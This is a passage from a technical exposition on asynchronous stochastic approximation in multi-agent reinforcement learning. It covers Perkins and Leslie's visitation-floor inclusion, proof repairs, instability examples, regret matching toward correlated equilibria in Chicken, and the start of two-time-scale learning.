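To write the iteration in vector form, let $\bar\alpha_{n+1}$ be the largest step size that any entry uses at stage $n+1$. The relative rate of entry $i$ is its own step size divided by $\bar\alpha_{n+1}$ if the learner updates it, and 0 otherwise. With these rates on the diagonal of a matrix $M_{n+1}$, the iteration becomes

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\bar\alpha_{n+1}M_{n+1}\big[F(x_n)+\xi_{n+1}+b_{n+1}\big].$$

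Time now advances by $\bar\alpha_{n+1}$ at each stage. For a learner that updates one entry per stage, $M_{n+1}$ has a single 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Over a long stretch these matrices average out to something less extreme, and Borkar (1998), in *Asynchronous stochastic approximations*, described the limit by the differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=M(t)\,F(x),$$

where $M(t)$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1.

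This description is correct but hard to use. $M(t)$ depends on the run, so nobody knows it in advance. The equation also changes with time, which rules out the usual theorems about attractors. If a diagonal entry of $M(t)$ falls to zero, the corresponding estimate stops changing, whatever its value. To exclude this, Konda and Borkar assumed in later work that all components receive updates at comparable rates in the limit. Perkins and Leslie object that one can't verify this assumption before running the process. The theory also required $F$ to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its values change at most in proportion to the change in $x$. This condition excludes best responses because they jump.

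Borkar could determine $M(t)$ by restricting the step sizes. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024) restate his condition in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. For every fixed fraction $y$ between 0 and 1, the first $yn$ step sizes must make up almost all of the sum of the first $n$ when $n$ is large. Steps of $1/n$ satisfy this, but steps of $n^{-0.6}$ don't, since the first half make up only about 76% of the total, even when $n$ is large. If the relative speeds of the entries also have limits, the condition makes all speeds equal, and the limiting equation for $K$ entries is $dx/dt=F(x)/K$. Its solutions follow the same curves as those of the synchronous equation, but more slowly. However, the assumption that the relative speeds have limits is doubtful for agents whose visit frequencies keep fluctuating.

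### Replacing the unknown matrix with a set

Perkins and Leslie do not try to find $M(t)$. They show that its diagonal entries stay between some positive number $\tau$ and 1, and then allow every matrix of this kind at every moment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\in\bar F(x)=\Omega_\tau\cdot F(x),\qquad \Omega_\tau=\big\{\mathrm{diag}(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K):\ \tau\le\omega_i\le1\big\}.$$

For example, if $F(x)=(2,-1)$ and $\tau=0.1$, then $\bar F(x)$ contains every velocity whose first component lies between 0.2 and 2 and whose second lies between $-1$ and $-0.1$. Each entry moves in the direction given by $F$, at an unknown speed. The inclusion no longer depends explicitly on time, so the theory of Benaïm and colleagues applies directly. However, one must prove stability for every pattern of rates in $\Omega_\tau$, including patterns that no actual run would produce.

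The theorem rests on five assumptions.

- A1. The estimates stay in a compact set, and the bias $b_n$ is bounded and tends to zero.
- A2. The step sizes never increase, tend to zero and have an infinite sum. For every $y$ between 0 and 1, the ratio $\alpha(yn)/\alpha(n)$, with $yn$ rounded down, stays below a constant $A_y$. An entry whose clock runs slow therefore can't have steps that are out of all proportion to the others. All steps of the form $n^{-a}$ with $0<a\le1$ qualify, so Borkar's extra restriction is gone.
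- A3. $F$ satisfies the three conditions for set-valued mean fields from the previous section: a closed graph, non-empty compact convex values, and at most linear growth.
- A4. Which entries the learner updates next depends on the past only through the entries it has just updated and the current estimates. For any fixed estimates, the updated sets form an irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain, which means that the chain can get from any set to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. Every entry belongs to at least one of the sets, and the transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in the estimates.
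- A5. Given the past, the noise is uncorrelated with the choice of entries to update, and it is small enough for the step sizes. One sufficient condition is that $\sum_n\alpha(n)^{1+q/2}$ is finite for some $q\ge2$ and the $q$-th moments of the noise are bounded. With $q=2$ this is the familiar condition on squared step sizes. Bounded noise has bounded moments of every order, so one can choose a larger $q$ and use much slower schedules. The alternative condition covers noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

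The key step, Lemma 3.4, is a lower bound on each entry's average relative rate over any window of time late in the run. The bound starts from A4, which guarantees a minimum visit frequency $p_{\min}$, meaning that late in the run the learner updates every entry in at least this fraction of stages. This has to hold within each late window as well as over the whole past, since an entry can meet the minimum on average and still go very long without an update.

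Two inequalities then give the result. An entry's own clock never runs ahead of the stage counter, and step sizes never increase, so an update at stage $n$ has a step of at least $\alpha(n)$. Over a window, the entry's steps therefore add up to at least about $p_{\min}\sum\alpha(n)$. On the other side, no clock falls far below $p_{\min}n$, so the time that elapses at stage $n$ is at most about $A\,\alpha(n)$, where $A$ is the constant from A2 for $y=p_{\min}$. Dividing the first bound by the second gives an average rate of at least

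$$\tau=\frac{p_{\min}}{A}.$$

For step sizes of $1/n$, $A$ is about $1/p_{\min}$ and the bound is about $p_{\min}^2$. This bound is very conservative. With two entries visited in the ratio 3 to 1, it gives $\tau=1/16$, but both entries have an average rate of $1/2$.

Theorem 3.1 concludes that under A1 to A5, with probability one, the interpolated path is an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory of $dx/dt\in\bar F(x)$.

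### Two repairs to the proof

The published proof has a mistake in the step that introduces the averaged rates. Perkins and Leslie replace each relative rate $u$ with $\max\{u,\tau\}$, which never falls below the floor $\tau$, and wrongly argue that both have the same average in the limit. For example, if an entry's rate alternates between 0 and 1 over equal lengths of time, its average is 0.5. With $\tau=0.1$, the replacement alternates between 0.1 and 1 and averages 0.55.

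The theorem still holds if we average the rates first. Over a short stretch of a late path, the estimates hardly change. When $F$ is single-valued, and therefore continuous under A3, $F_i(x)$ hardly changes either. The movement of entry $i$ is then close to $F_i(x)$ times the entry's average rate over the stretch, which is between $\tau$ and 1 by Lemma 3.4. If $F_i(x)$ is an interval, the movement lies between the products of the average rate with the two endpoints, so the conclusion is the same.

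This argument treats the entries separately, which is a real restriction for set-valued fields. Suppose $F(x)$ consists of all pairs $(s,s)$ with $-1\le s\le1$, so that both entries always have the same velocity, and suppose the learner updates them in turn. A run can use $s=1$ whenever it updates the first entry and $s=-1$ whenever it updates the second. The first estimate then rises while the second falls, but no velocity in $\Omega_\tau\cdot F(x)$ has entries of opposite sign. This set is also not convex, contrary to a general remark in the paper. With $\tau=1/2$ it contains $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-1)$ but not their midpoint, $(\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$.

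The theorem requires $F(x)$ to be a product, so that each entry's velocity can be chosen independently of the others. Entries that always update together, such as the action probabilities for one state, can count as a single block with a common rate. Single-valued fields and best responses chosen separately in each state satisfy this condition automatically.

### The floor must be positive, but nobody has to know it

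If $\tau$ were zero, a velocity of zero would be allowed everywhere, so every constant path would be a solution and no Lyapunov function could decrease along all solutions. The learning process itself can also stall in this way. Suppose play visits an entry only at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The entry gets infinitely many updates, but only 20 in the first million stages. With steps of $1/n$ on its local clock, these add up to 3.6, while the steps of an entry updated at every stage add up to 14.4. The ratio keeps falling towards zero, so the rarely visited entry eventually stops moving on the time scale of the busy one.

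The exact value of $\tau$ matters much less. By Corollary 3.2, the estimates converge to $A$ with probability one if the same set $A$ is a global attractor of the inclusion for every $\tau>0$. This condition covers every positive floor, so the run's own floor need not be known. In practice, one looks for a single Lyapunov function that decreases for every choice of positive rates. A smaller floor may slow the decrease, but the estimates still converge to the same set.

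### Where the floor comes from, and what it costs

Perkins and Leslie obtain $p_{\min}$ from the Markov chain in A4. If the estimates were frozen at $x$, the chain would visit each set of entries in a positive fraction of stages. This fraction varies continuously with $x$ because the transition probabilities do, and a continuous positive function on a compact set has a positive minimum. The estimates actually change, but more and more slowly, so over a late window of stages the chain behaves almost as if they were frozen.

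In a game, this requires that play can get from any state to any other and that every agent keeps trying every action with at least some fixed positive probability. If exploration falls to zero, so does the floor, and the theorem no longer applies.

The smoothness condition also rules out the common practice of usually playing the action with the highest Q-value, because the agent's behaviour then changes abruptly when two values cross. The learner that Perkins and Leslie analyse instead stores a policy, moves it gradually towards the best response, and plays it with some exploration mixed in, so its behaviour depends continuously on what it has stored.

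A4 is stronger than necessary, and Q-learning doesn't quite satisfy it as written. The next state can be inferred in some cases from the last change to the table, so the recorded past may predict the next update better than the current entry and estimates do. The rest of the proof uses A4 only to get a positive lower bound on how often each entry is visited, and a simpler argument gives that bound without A4. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, play visits entry $i$ within the next $L$ stages with probability at least $c>0$. If we divide the run into blocks of $L$ stages, the law of large numbers for dependent events implies that at least a fraction $c$ of the blocks contain a visit in the long run, so the visit frequency is at least $c/L$. The same argument applies within late windows, because they contain more and more blocks. Such $L$ and $c$ exist if all states can be reached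 from one another and every joint action keeps a minimum probability, even when behaviour changes abruptly.

Joint-action tables make the floor very low. Suppose four agents have two actions each, and each explores independently with probability $\epsilon=0.1$ by picking one of its actions at random. An action that an agent would otherwise never play then has probability 0.05. If all four agents avoid their part of some joint action, that joint action has probability

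$$0.05^4=\frac{1}{160{,}000}$$

at each visit to the state. After 1.6 million visits, the learners can expect ten samples of it. With ten agents, the probability is about one in ten trillion. Local clocks can make the average speeds more equal, but they can't supply the missing samples, so the estimate for such an entry remains noisy for a very long time.

The entries that matter most for equilibrium conditions are usually less rare. An agent needs them to see whether it would gain by deviating alone. If each of the four agents plays a preferred action whenever it isn't exploring, a given joint action in which exactly one agent departs from its preference has probability $0.05\cdot0.95^3\approx0.043$, or about one in 23. The theorem's floor still has to hold for the whole table, including the entries for four simultaneous deviations.

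### Uneven rates can destroy stability

A positive floor guarantees that every entry keeps moving. It doesn't guarantee that they converge. Consider two estimates with the linear mean field

$$F(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}x.$$

With equal rates, solutions of $dx/dt=F(x)$ spiral into zero, because the eigenvalues are about $-0.25\pm0.66i$ and have negative real parts. Now slow the second entry to 0.4 of its speed. The matrix becomes

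$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\0.4&-0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about $0.05\pm0.44i$. Solutions spiral outwards and roughly double in size with each turn.

The first estimate reinforces its own errors, and only the second estimate counteracts them. This works if the second adjusts quickly enough, which for constant rates means more than half as fast as the first. As the table of relative speeds shows, a learner with local clocks and steps of $n^{-0.6}$ misses this threshold if play visits the second entry only a tenth as often as the first. Steps of $1/n$ would make the two speeds equal if the visit frequencies converged. Corollary 3.2 does not apply to this field, because zero fails to be an attractor for some $\tau>0$.

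The same thing happens in differential temporal difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy from observed transitions. It subtracts a running estimate of the average reward instead of discounting, and a parameter sets how fast that estimate moves relative to the values. With local clocks, the algorithm converges for every positive setting of the parameter. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, constructed a case in which it diverges with a global clock. They prove that the corresponding differential equation is unstable and observe the divergence in experiments. With a global clock, the algorithm is always stable when the parameter is small enough. Larger settings can make it unstable, and raising the parameter further can make it stable again.

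The global clock multiplies the matrix of the differential equation by a diagonal matrix of visit frequencies, as slowing the second entry did above. This does not prevent discounted temporal difference learning from converging, and Antrobius and Zhang know of no discounted algorithm that converges with local clocks and diverges with a global one. They attribute the difference to the matrix $I-\rho P$, where $P$ contains the transition probabilities under the policy. This is a nonsingular M-matrix, and such matrices remain stable when multiplied by any positive diagonal matrix.

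### Contractions survive

Discounting also protects nonlinear fields, and it does so when the rates change over time. Let $F(x)=G(x)-x$, where $G$ is a contraction with factor $\rho$ in the sup norm, the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. Let $x^*$ be its fixed point. For given rates $\omega_i$ between $\tau$ and 1, the rescaled map moves each entry only part of the way to its target:

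$$G_\omega(x)_i=(1-\omega_i)\,x_i+\omega_i\,G(x)_i.$$

For any two points $x$ and $y$,

$$|G_\omega(x)_i-G_\omega(y)_i|\le(1-\omega_i)\,\|x-y\|_\infty+\omega_i\,\rho\,\|x-y\|_\infty\le\big[1-\tau(1-\rho)\big]\,\|x-y\|_\infty.$$

So $G_\omega$ is again a contraction, with factor $1-\tau(1-\rho)$ and the same fixed point. In continuous time, the largest error $W(x)=\|x-x^*\|_\infty$ is a Lyapunov function. The error of whichever entry is currently furthest from its fixed-point value shrinks at a relative rate of at least $\tau(1-\rho)$, so $W$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\tau(1-\rho)t}$. This holds for every $\tau>0$, as Corollary 3.2 requires.

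In the unstable example, the second entry had to be updated quickly to keep the first from diverging. Under a sup-norm contraction, updating the entry with the largest error reduces that error regardless of how the other entries are updated, so no entry has to be updated before another.

The Q-values of a fixed policy fit this description. The target for $Q_k(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus $\rho$ times an average of other entries. Averaging can't increase the largest difference between two tables, so the target map has factor $\rho$. Perkins and Leslie use this to show that a learner's values approach the correct ones while its policy is fixed. They then extend the theorem to a policy that changes on a slower time scale.

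Convergence doesn't require a visitation floor when the update is a contraction. Tsitsiklis's single-agent theorem shows that updating each entry infinitely often is enough under the usual step-size conditions. The floor is meant for fields without a contraction, such as those of best responses and average-reward learning.

Convergence under asynchronous updates can still be slow. Even in the favourable case of steps of $1/n$ and balanced rates, with $\rho=0.9$, the bound on the error along solutions shrinks like $n^{-(1-\rho)}=n^{-0.1}$, so halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many stages. The bound is exact when all rewards are zero and all entries start at the same positive value.

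Fields that point straight downhill are safe too. If $F=-\nabla W$ for a smooth function $W$, then rates of at least $\tau$ give

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\sum_i\omega_i\Big(\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\le-\tau\,\|\nabla W\|^2,$$

so $W$ falls until the gradient vanishes. *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) uses an inclusion of this form for its value estimates and applies the theorems of Perkins and Leslie to prove convergence.

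### Later work on the assumptions

Recent work has made the most progress on boundedness, which A1 assumes. Yu and colleagues prove it with a criterion due to Borkar and Sean Meyn, which concerns the mean field $F$ at large scales. If $F(cx)/c$ approaches a limiting field as $c$ grows, and every solution of that limiting field converges to the origin, then the estimates stay bounded. For the Q-values of a fixed policy, the rewards vanish in the limit and only the contraction remains, so the criterion holds. Borkar and Meyn had asserted the asynchronous version in 2000 without an explicit proof, and several convergence results for average-reward Q-learning depended on it. Yu and colleagues supply the proof, and they allow both the noise and the bias to grow with the estimates, as long as the bias becomes negligible relative to the estimates.

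Under certain conditions, the estimates settle at a single point when the equilibria form a connected set, though that point can vary from run to run. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) applies the same framework to problems in which the time between decisions is random.

The original Borkar–Meyn criterion requires independent noise, but a reinforcement learner's data come from a Markov chain. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) extends the criterion to that case. If the learner's policy changes, so do the chain's transition probabilities. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers this kind of noise and gives a rate at which the expected squared distance to a target set shrinks, which Perkins and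 Leslie's theorem does not.

Agents that exchange estimates also face delays. *Asynchronous stochastic approximations with asymptotically biased errors and deep multi-agent learning* (Ramaswamy, Bhatnagar and Quevedo, 2019) allows these delays to grow without bound, provided they become negligible relative to the number of stages. It also allows approximation errors that never vanish, and relates their size to the set that the estimates approach.

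These gains still depend on older restrictions. Yu and colleagues still require each value to be visited with some minimum frequency and, like Ramaswamy and colleagues, they use Borkar's balanced step sizes. Both groups also assume a Lipschitz mean field, so neither result covers an agent that switches abruptly between best responses.

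## Why does regret matching lead to correlated equilibria in a repeated game?

In a game with a single state and fixed payoffs, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria exactly when every agent's positive regrets shrink to zero. It is therefore enough for each agent to follow a rule that shrinks its own positive regrets to zero. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced, is such a rule.

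### Two rules for acting on regret

For a single agent, whose index $k$ we omit, let $R^+(i,j)$ be the positive part of its regret for having played $i$ instead of $j$. In the original rule of Hart and Mas-Colell, an agent that last played $i$ switches to each other action $j$ with probability $R^+(i,j)/\mu$ and otherwise repeats $i$. The constant $\mu$ must exceed $2M(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of actions and $M$ bounds the size of the payoffs, so that the agent always has a positive probability of repeating its last action.

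In Chicken, $M=7$ and $m=2$, so $\mu=15$ is large enough. Suppose the four cells appear equally often in the record. Each driver then has a regret of 1/4 for daring and no positive regret for giving way. A driver that dared at the last stage gives way at the next with probability $1/60$, while one that gave way does so again.

The variant analysed here removes the dependence on the last action. The switching probabilities define a Markov chain on the agent's actions, and the agent draws its next action from an invariant distribution $p$ of that chain, meaning one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. Every finite chain has at least one. The constant $\mu$ drops out, which leaves the balance equations

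$$\sum_{i\ne j}p(i)\,R^+(i,j)=p(j)\sum_{i\ne j}R^+(j,i)\qquad\text{for every action } j.$$

The left-hand side is the probability flowing into $j$, up to the factor $\mu$, and the right-hand side is the probability flowing out. With the record above, the equations give $p(\text{dare})\cdot\tfrac14=0$, so the driver is certain to give way at the next stage, whatever it did last. If both of a driver's regrets are positive, it plays each action with probability proportional to its regret for having played the other.

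The variant requires solving a system of linear equations at every stage. Hart and Mas-Colell prefer the original rule as a model of simple behaviour, but the variant has a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee. Hakami and Dehghan use the variant in CNRQ, with some exploration mixed in.

### The inclusion for the regret matrix

Suppose the agent draws its action from $p$ and the others draw theirs from a distribution $y$ over their joint actions. Let $u(j,y)$ be the agent's expected payoff from $j$. The next stage then contributes

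$$C(i,j)=p(i)\,\big[u(j,y)-u(i,y)\big]$$

to the entry for $i$ and $j$ on average. The factor $p(i)$ appears because a stage counts towards this entry only if the agent plays $i$. The regret matrix is a running average of such contributions, so its differential inclusion is

$$\frac{dR}{dt}\in\big\{\,C-R\;:\;p\text{ solves the balance equations for }R,\;\;y\text{ arbitrary}\,\big\}.$$

If the agent has no positive regret, every $p$ solves the equations, so the agent may play any action. As before, $y$ may depend on the history of play but not on the action the agent draws at the same stage. The opponents may also coordinate with one another.

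The limit theorem of Benaïm and colleagues requires a convex set of velocities, but this set is not always convex. For example, suppose a driver has no positive regrets. If both drivers give way, the stage contributes $(1,0)$ to that driver's regrets for giving way and for daring. If both dare, it contributes $(0,2)$. The midpoint $(\tfrac12,1)$ cannot occur, because the two expected contributions are never both positive when the drivers randomise independently.

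In their second paper, Benaïm and colleagues replace the set with a larger one that allows the average contribution of any joint distribution, correlated or not, as long as $\sum_{i,j}R^+(i,j)\,C(i,j)=0$. These contributions form a convex set, and the graph is closed. It remains to show that the rule always produces such contributions.

### Why the opponents drop out

The Lyapunov function is half the sum of the squared positive regrets:

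$$W(R)=\frac12\sum_{i,j}\big[R^+(i,j)\big]^2.$$

It is zero exactly when the agent has no positive regret. It is also differentiable, and its derivative with respect to $R(i,j)$ is $R^+(i,j)$. Along a solution of the inclusion,

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}R^+(i,j)\,C(i,j)-\sum_{i,j}R^+(i,j)\,R(i,j).$$

The second sum equals $2W$. In the first, we insert the formula for $C$ and collect the terms that contain $u(j,y)$:

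$$\sum_{i,j}R^+(i,j)\,p(i)\big[u(j,y)-u(i,y)\big]=\sum_j u(j,y)\Big[\sum_i p(i)R^+(i,j)-p(j)\sum_i R^+(j,i)\Big].$$

By the balance equations, each bracket on the right is zero. The distribution $y$ appears only in the factors $u(j,y)$, so the sum vanishes whatever the opponents do, and

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-2W.$$

We can see without algebra that the first sum in $dW/dt$ is zero. Suppose the agent draws an action from $p$ and, before playing it, makes one random switch with probabilities $R^+(i,j)/\mu$. The sum is $\mu$ times the expected gain from this switch. Because $p$ is invariant, the switch doesn't change the distribution of the agent's action, so the expected gain is zero against any $y$.

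As a numerical check in Chicken, suppose 90% of the record follows the mixed Nash equilibrium and the other 10% is split evenly between the cell where both drivers give way and the cell where they crash. The Nash part contributes no regret. The rest gives each driver a regret of $0.05\cdot(7-6)=0.05$ for giving way and $0.05\cdot(2-0)=0.1$ for daring. By the balance equation $0.05\,p(\text{give way})=0.1\,p(\text{dare})$, each driver then gives way with probability 2/3.

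If the other driver gives way, the expected contributions to the two regrets are $2/3$ and $-1/3$, and the first sum is $0.05\cdot\tfrac23-0.1\cdot\tfrac13=0$. If the other driver dares, the contributions are $-4/3$ and $2/3$, and the sum is again zero. The opponent can raise one regret only by lowering the other, and the driver's mixture makes the two effects on $W$ cancel. In both cases $W=0.00625$ and $dW/dt=-0.0125$.

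Once $W$ reaches zero it stays there, because it must decrease wherever it is positive. The set of matrices without positive entries therefore attracts every solution, and by the limit theorem the agent's actual regrets approach this set with probability one.

Hart and Mas-Colell reach the same conclusion through Blackwell's approachability theorem, which gives conditions under which an agent can steer its average vector payoff into a given convex set. Here the vector payoff is the matrix of contributions from one stage, and the target is the set of matrices without positive entries. Because of the cancellation, the expected contribution is perpendicular to the line from the target to the current average. Adding it to the average with a small enough step brings the average closer to the target.

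### How fast the regrets shrink

Noise makes the regrets shrink more slowly in the actual process than along solutions of the inclusion. Along these solutions, $W$ falls like $e^{-2t}$, so with steps of $1/n$ the regrets would shrink like $1/n$. (Benaïm and colleagues state the slower decay $e^{-t}$ for the squared distance, which fits the random process, but their inequality gives $e^{-2t}$.)

The cancellation also yields a bound at finite times, with no differential inclusion involved. Let $S_n$ be the sum of the squared positive parts of the total regrets $nR_n$. If one stage adds a matrix $A$ to these totals, then

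$$S_{n+1}\le S_n+2\sum_{i,j}\big(nR_n(i,j)\big)^+A(i,j)+\sum_{i,j}A(i,j)^2.$$

Given the history, the middle term has mean zero by the same argument as before. In Chicken, the last term is at most 4, because switching actions never changes a driver's payoff by more than 2 and only one row of $A$ is non-zero. So $S_n$ is at most $4n$ on average, and the average regrets satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i,j}\big[R_n^+(i,j)\big]^2\le\frac4n.$$

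After 10,000 stages against any opponent, the root-mean-square length of the vector of positive regrets is at most 0.02. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that no strategy can guarantee a better order than $1/\sqrt n$, because even opponents who play fixed mixed strategies produce random errors of that size.

The inclusion is still useful because it separates the drift from the noise, so we can change the rates at which entries move and check the effect on $W$ alone.

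### From one agent's regrets to joint play

If all agents follow the rule, rather than just one, the positive entries of every regret matrix converge to zero, and the frequencies of joint play converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. No referee is needed because each agent conditions its mixture on the same history, so their actions can be correlated over time even though they randomise independently at each stage.

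The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the frequencies approach. In Chicken, the set of correlated equilibria includes both the referee's draw, worth 5 to each driver, and the outcome in which one driver always gives way and earns 2 each round. When no agent has a positive regret, the variant does not specify how the agents act, and the frequencies may keep moving within the set.

Under the original rule, an agent with no positive regret for its last action repeats that action. If the empirical frequencies of joint actions form a correlated equilibrium at every stage from some point on, the agents therefore repeat one joint action forever, and it must be a pure Nash equilibrium. So the frequencies either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or, as Hart and Mas-Colell observe, leave the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often, by ever smaller amounts.

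Under the original rule, the frequencies of play therefore cannot converge to the referee's draw, though they can pass near this equilibrium, perhaps repeatedly. All regrets under the draw are $-1/3$, so any record close to it has no positive regrets either. At such a record, the drivers would keep playing the same cell, which would move the frequencies away from the draw.

### What the original rule can't guarantee

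Under the original rule, the next action depends on the last one as well as on the regrets. The expected contribution of a single stage therefore need not cancel, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose the other driver always copies the first driver's last action. With $\mu=15$, the first driver usually repeats its last action, so most stages end with both giving way or both daring, the outcomes that create regret. Balancing the long-run frequencies shows that the first driver's regrets settle near 0.53 for giving way and 0.76 for daring.

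The same opponent achieves nothing against the variant. Given the record, the variant's next action is independent of its last one, so copying the last action is just another choice of $y$. (An opponent who could copy the current action would defeat both rules.)

Hart and Mas-Colell's main theorem assumes that every agent uses the original rule, although they mention that the rule also works against a wide class of other behaviour. Their proof groups the stages into blocks whose length is about $n^{2/5}$ around stage $n$. Within a block the regrets hardly change, so an agent's actions behave almost like a Markov chain with fixed switching probabilities.

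The cancellation applies once the chain reaches its invariant distribution, but this takes longer and longer because switching becomes rarer as regrets shrink. The proof therefore bounds the term that fails to cancel after $w$ steps. This term is proportional to the difference between the chain's distributions after $w$ and $w+1$ steps. The difference is at most of order $1/\sqrt w$, because an agent that often repeats its action has nearly the same distribution over actions after one more step.

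Inertia, a positive probability of repeating the last action, is essential to this argument. Suppose instead that drivers always switched when they had a positive regret for their last action, and that both start by giving way. Each regrets it, so both dare and crash. Each then regrets daring, so both give way, and they alternate forever. Their regrets approach 1/2 for giving way and 1 for daring, so the record does not approach a correlated equilibrium. With inertia, one driver eventually switches while the other does not, which breaks the cycle.

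### Other rules with the same cancellation

An agent that only wants to avoid regretting its failure to stick to one fixed action can use a simpler rule. Let $D(j)$ be the average amount it would have gained by playing $j$ at every stage, and let it play $j$ with probability proportional to $D^+(j)$. The terms now cancel because

$$\sum_j D^+(j)\Big[u(j,y)-\sum_i p(i)\,u(i,y)\Big]=0$$

when $p$ is proportional to $D^+$. There are no equations to solve. If all agents follow this rule, the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which in games with more than two actions per agent can be larger than the set of correlated equilibria.

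Functions other than the sum of squares can also serve as the Lyapunov function. Benaïm and colleagues, following Hart and Mas-Colell, allow a family of potential functions and compute $p$ from the derivative of the one they choose. For example, if $P$ is the sum of the positive regrets, each raised to a power $q>1$, the agent replaces $R^+$ with $(R^+)^{q-1}$ in the balance equations, and $dP/dt=-qP$. A larger $q$ concentrates switching on the largest regrets.

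A version of the result also holds for conditional smooth fictitious play. For each action $i$, the agent computes a smoothed best response to what the others did when it played $i$. It then chooses a mixture that stays the same when it replaces each action $i$ with that response. This too cancels the effect of the opponents' current play, but the smoothing leaves an error, so regret ends up below a chosen tolerance instead of vanishing.

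Exploration has a similar effect. Suppose a driver in Chicken picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows the variant. The second part of its behaviour cancels as before, and exploration adds at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2W}$ to $dW/dt$. The length $\sqrt{2W}$ of the vector of positive regrets then satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sqrt{2W}\le-\sqrt{2W}+\epsilon,$$

so in the long run it is at most $\epsilon$. The repeated game doesn't need this exploration, since the agent knows its payoffs and sees the others' actions, and can work out every regret without trying every action.

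The agent can update its totals without using the action it drew. At each stage, it can add $p(i)[u(j,a_{-k})-u(i,a_{-k})]$ to every row $i$, where $a_{-k}$ is what the others actually played. Benaïm and colleagues prove that the resulting matrix has the same limit points as the actual regrets.

### One rate for all regrets of a state

Now let the agents play several such games, one for each state, with fixed payoffs in each. An agent keeps a separate regret matrix for each state and updates it only when play visits that state. In the inclusion of Perkins and Leslie, the matrix for state $s$ then moves at an unknown rate $\omega_s$ between the visitation floor $\tau$ and 1. The common factor $\omega_s$ multiplies every term for that state, so the cancellation survives. If $W_s$ is the Lyapunov function for state $s$ and $W$ is the sum over states,

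$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-2\sum_s\omega_sW_s\le-2\tau W.$$

The same function works for every positive lower bound on the rates, even if the rates change over time. Hakami and Dehghan use $W$ in this form, and their algorithm has one local clock for all the regrets of a state.

This would no longer work if each entry had its own rate $\omega(i,j)$. The bracket multiplying $u(j,y)$ would become

$$\sum_i\omega(i,j)\,p(i)R^+(i,j)-p(j)\sum_i\omega(j,i)\,R^+(j,i),$$

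and the balance equations do not make this zero. Return to the driver with regrets of 0.05 and 0.1, facing an opponent who gives way. Let the first regret move at rate 1 and the second at rate 0.2.

| | Regret for giving way | Regret for daring | Total $dW/dt$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 0.05 | 0.1 | |
| Expected contribution from play | 0.667 | −0.333 | |
| Velocity at rate 1 | 0.617 | −0.433 | |
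| Effect on $W$ if both have rate 1 | 0.0308 | −0.0433 | −0.0125 |
| Effect on $W$ with rates 1 and 0.2 | 0.0308 | −0.0087 | +0.0222 |

When both regrets move at the same rate, the fall in the second more than makes up for the rise in the first. When the second moves at a fifth of that rate, it falls too slowly to offset the rise, so $W$ increases.

A rising $W$ does not yet prove that regrets persist, since another Lyapunov function might still work. If the rates are constant, one does. Divide each squared regret by its rate:

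$$\tilde W=\frac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{R^+(i,j)^2}{\omega(i,j)}.$$

The rates then drop out of the derivative, which is $-\sum_{i,j}R^+(i,j)^2$, so the regrets vanish. In the example, $\tilde W$ falls at a rate of 0.0125 while $W$ rises. But $\tilde W$ depends on the rates, which can change under the inclusion.

The failure does occur when the rates change over time. Suppose the opponent gives way in a random 80% of stages and dares in the rest. When the opponent gives way, the driver always updates its regret for giving way but updates its regret for daring only one time in five. When the opponent dares, the driver does the reverse. Each regret's update rate therefore stays between 0.2 and 1, and is high exactly when the opponent's action increases that regret.

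With a common step size of $1/n$, the stored regrets settle near 0.40 for giving way and 0.35 for daring, and the driver keeps giving way in about 47% of stages. Against this opponent, daring earns 5.6 on average and giving way earns 5.2. Averaged equally over all stages, the driver's true regret for giving way therefore stays near $0.47\cdot0.4\approx0.19$.

The two entries of the stored matrix average over different selections of stages, so the matrix is no longer the regret matrix of any single record of play. If all entries share one rate, they average over the same weighted record, so an equilibrium condition can be read from the matrix.

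## How can values and play be learned at the same time?

Regret matching needs fixed payoffs, and the contraction argument for Q-values needs a fixed policy. Learners in a stochastic game have neither, because their Q-values depend on how they play and their play depends on their Q-values. Time-scale separation gets around this by choosing step sizes so that one group of estimates moves ever more slowly relative to the other. While the fast estimates adjust, the slow ones hardly change, so one can treat them as fixed. The fast estimates have time to settle before the slow ones move noticeably.

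### Borkar's two time scales

Let $x$ hold the slow estimates and $y$ the fast ones. If every entry is updated at every stage, the two iterations are

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\alpha(n+1)\big[F(x_n,y_n)+\text{noise}\big],\qquad y_{n+1}=y_n+\gamma(n+1)\big[G(x_n,y_n)+\text{noise}\big],$$

with $\alpha(n)/\gamma(n)\to0$. Borkar introduced this scheme in 1997. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, calls the slow part "quasi-static" and the fast part "quasi-equilibrated", and compares the fast part to a subroutine that runs alongside the main algorithm. Suppose that for each fixed $x$ the equation $dy/dt=G(x,y)$ has a single globally stable point $\Lambda(x)$, which is Lipschitz continuous in $x$. The slow estimates then follow

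$$\frac{dx}{dt}=F\big(x,\Lambda(x)\big).$$

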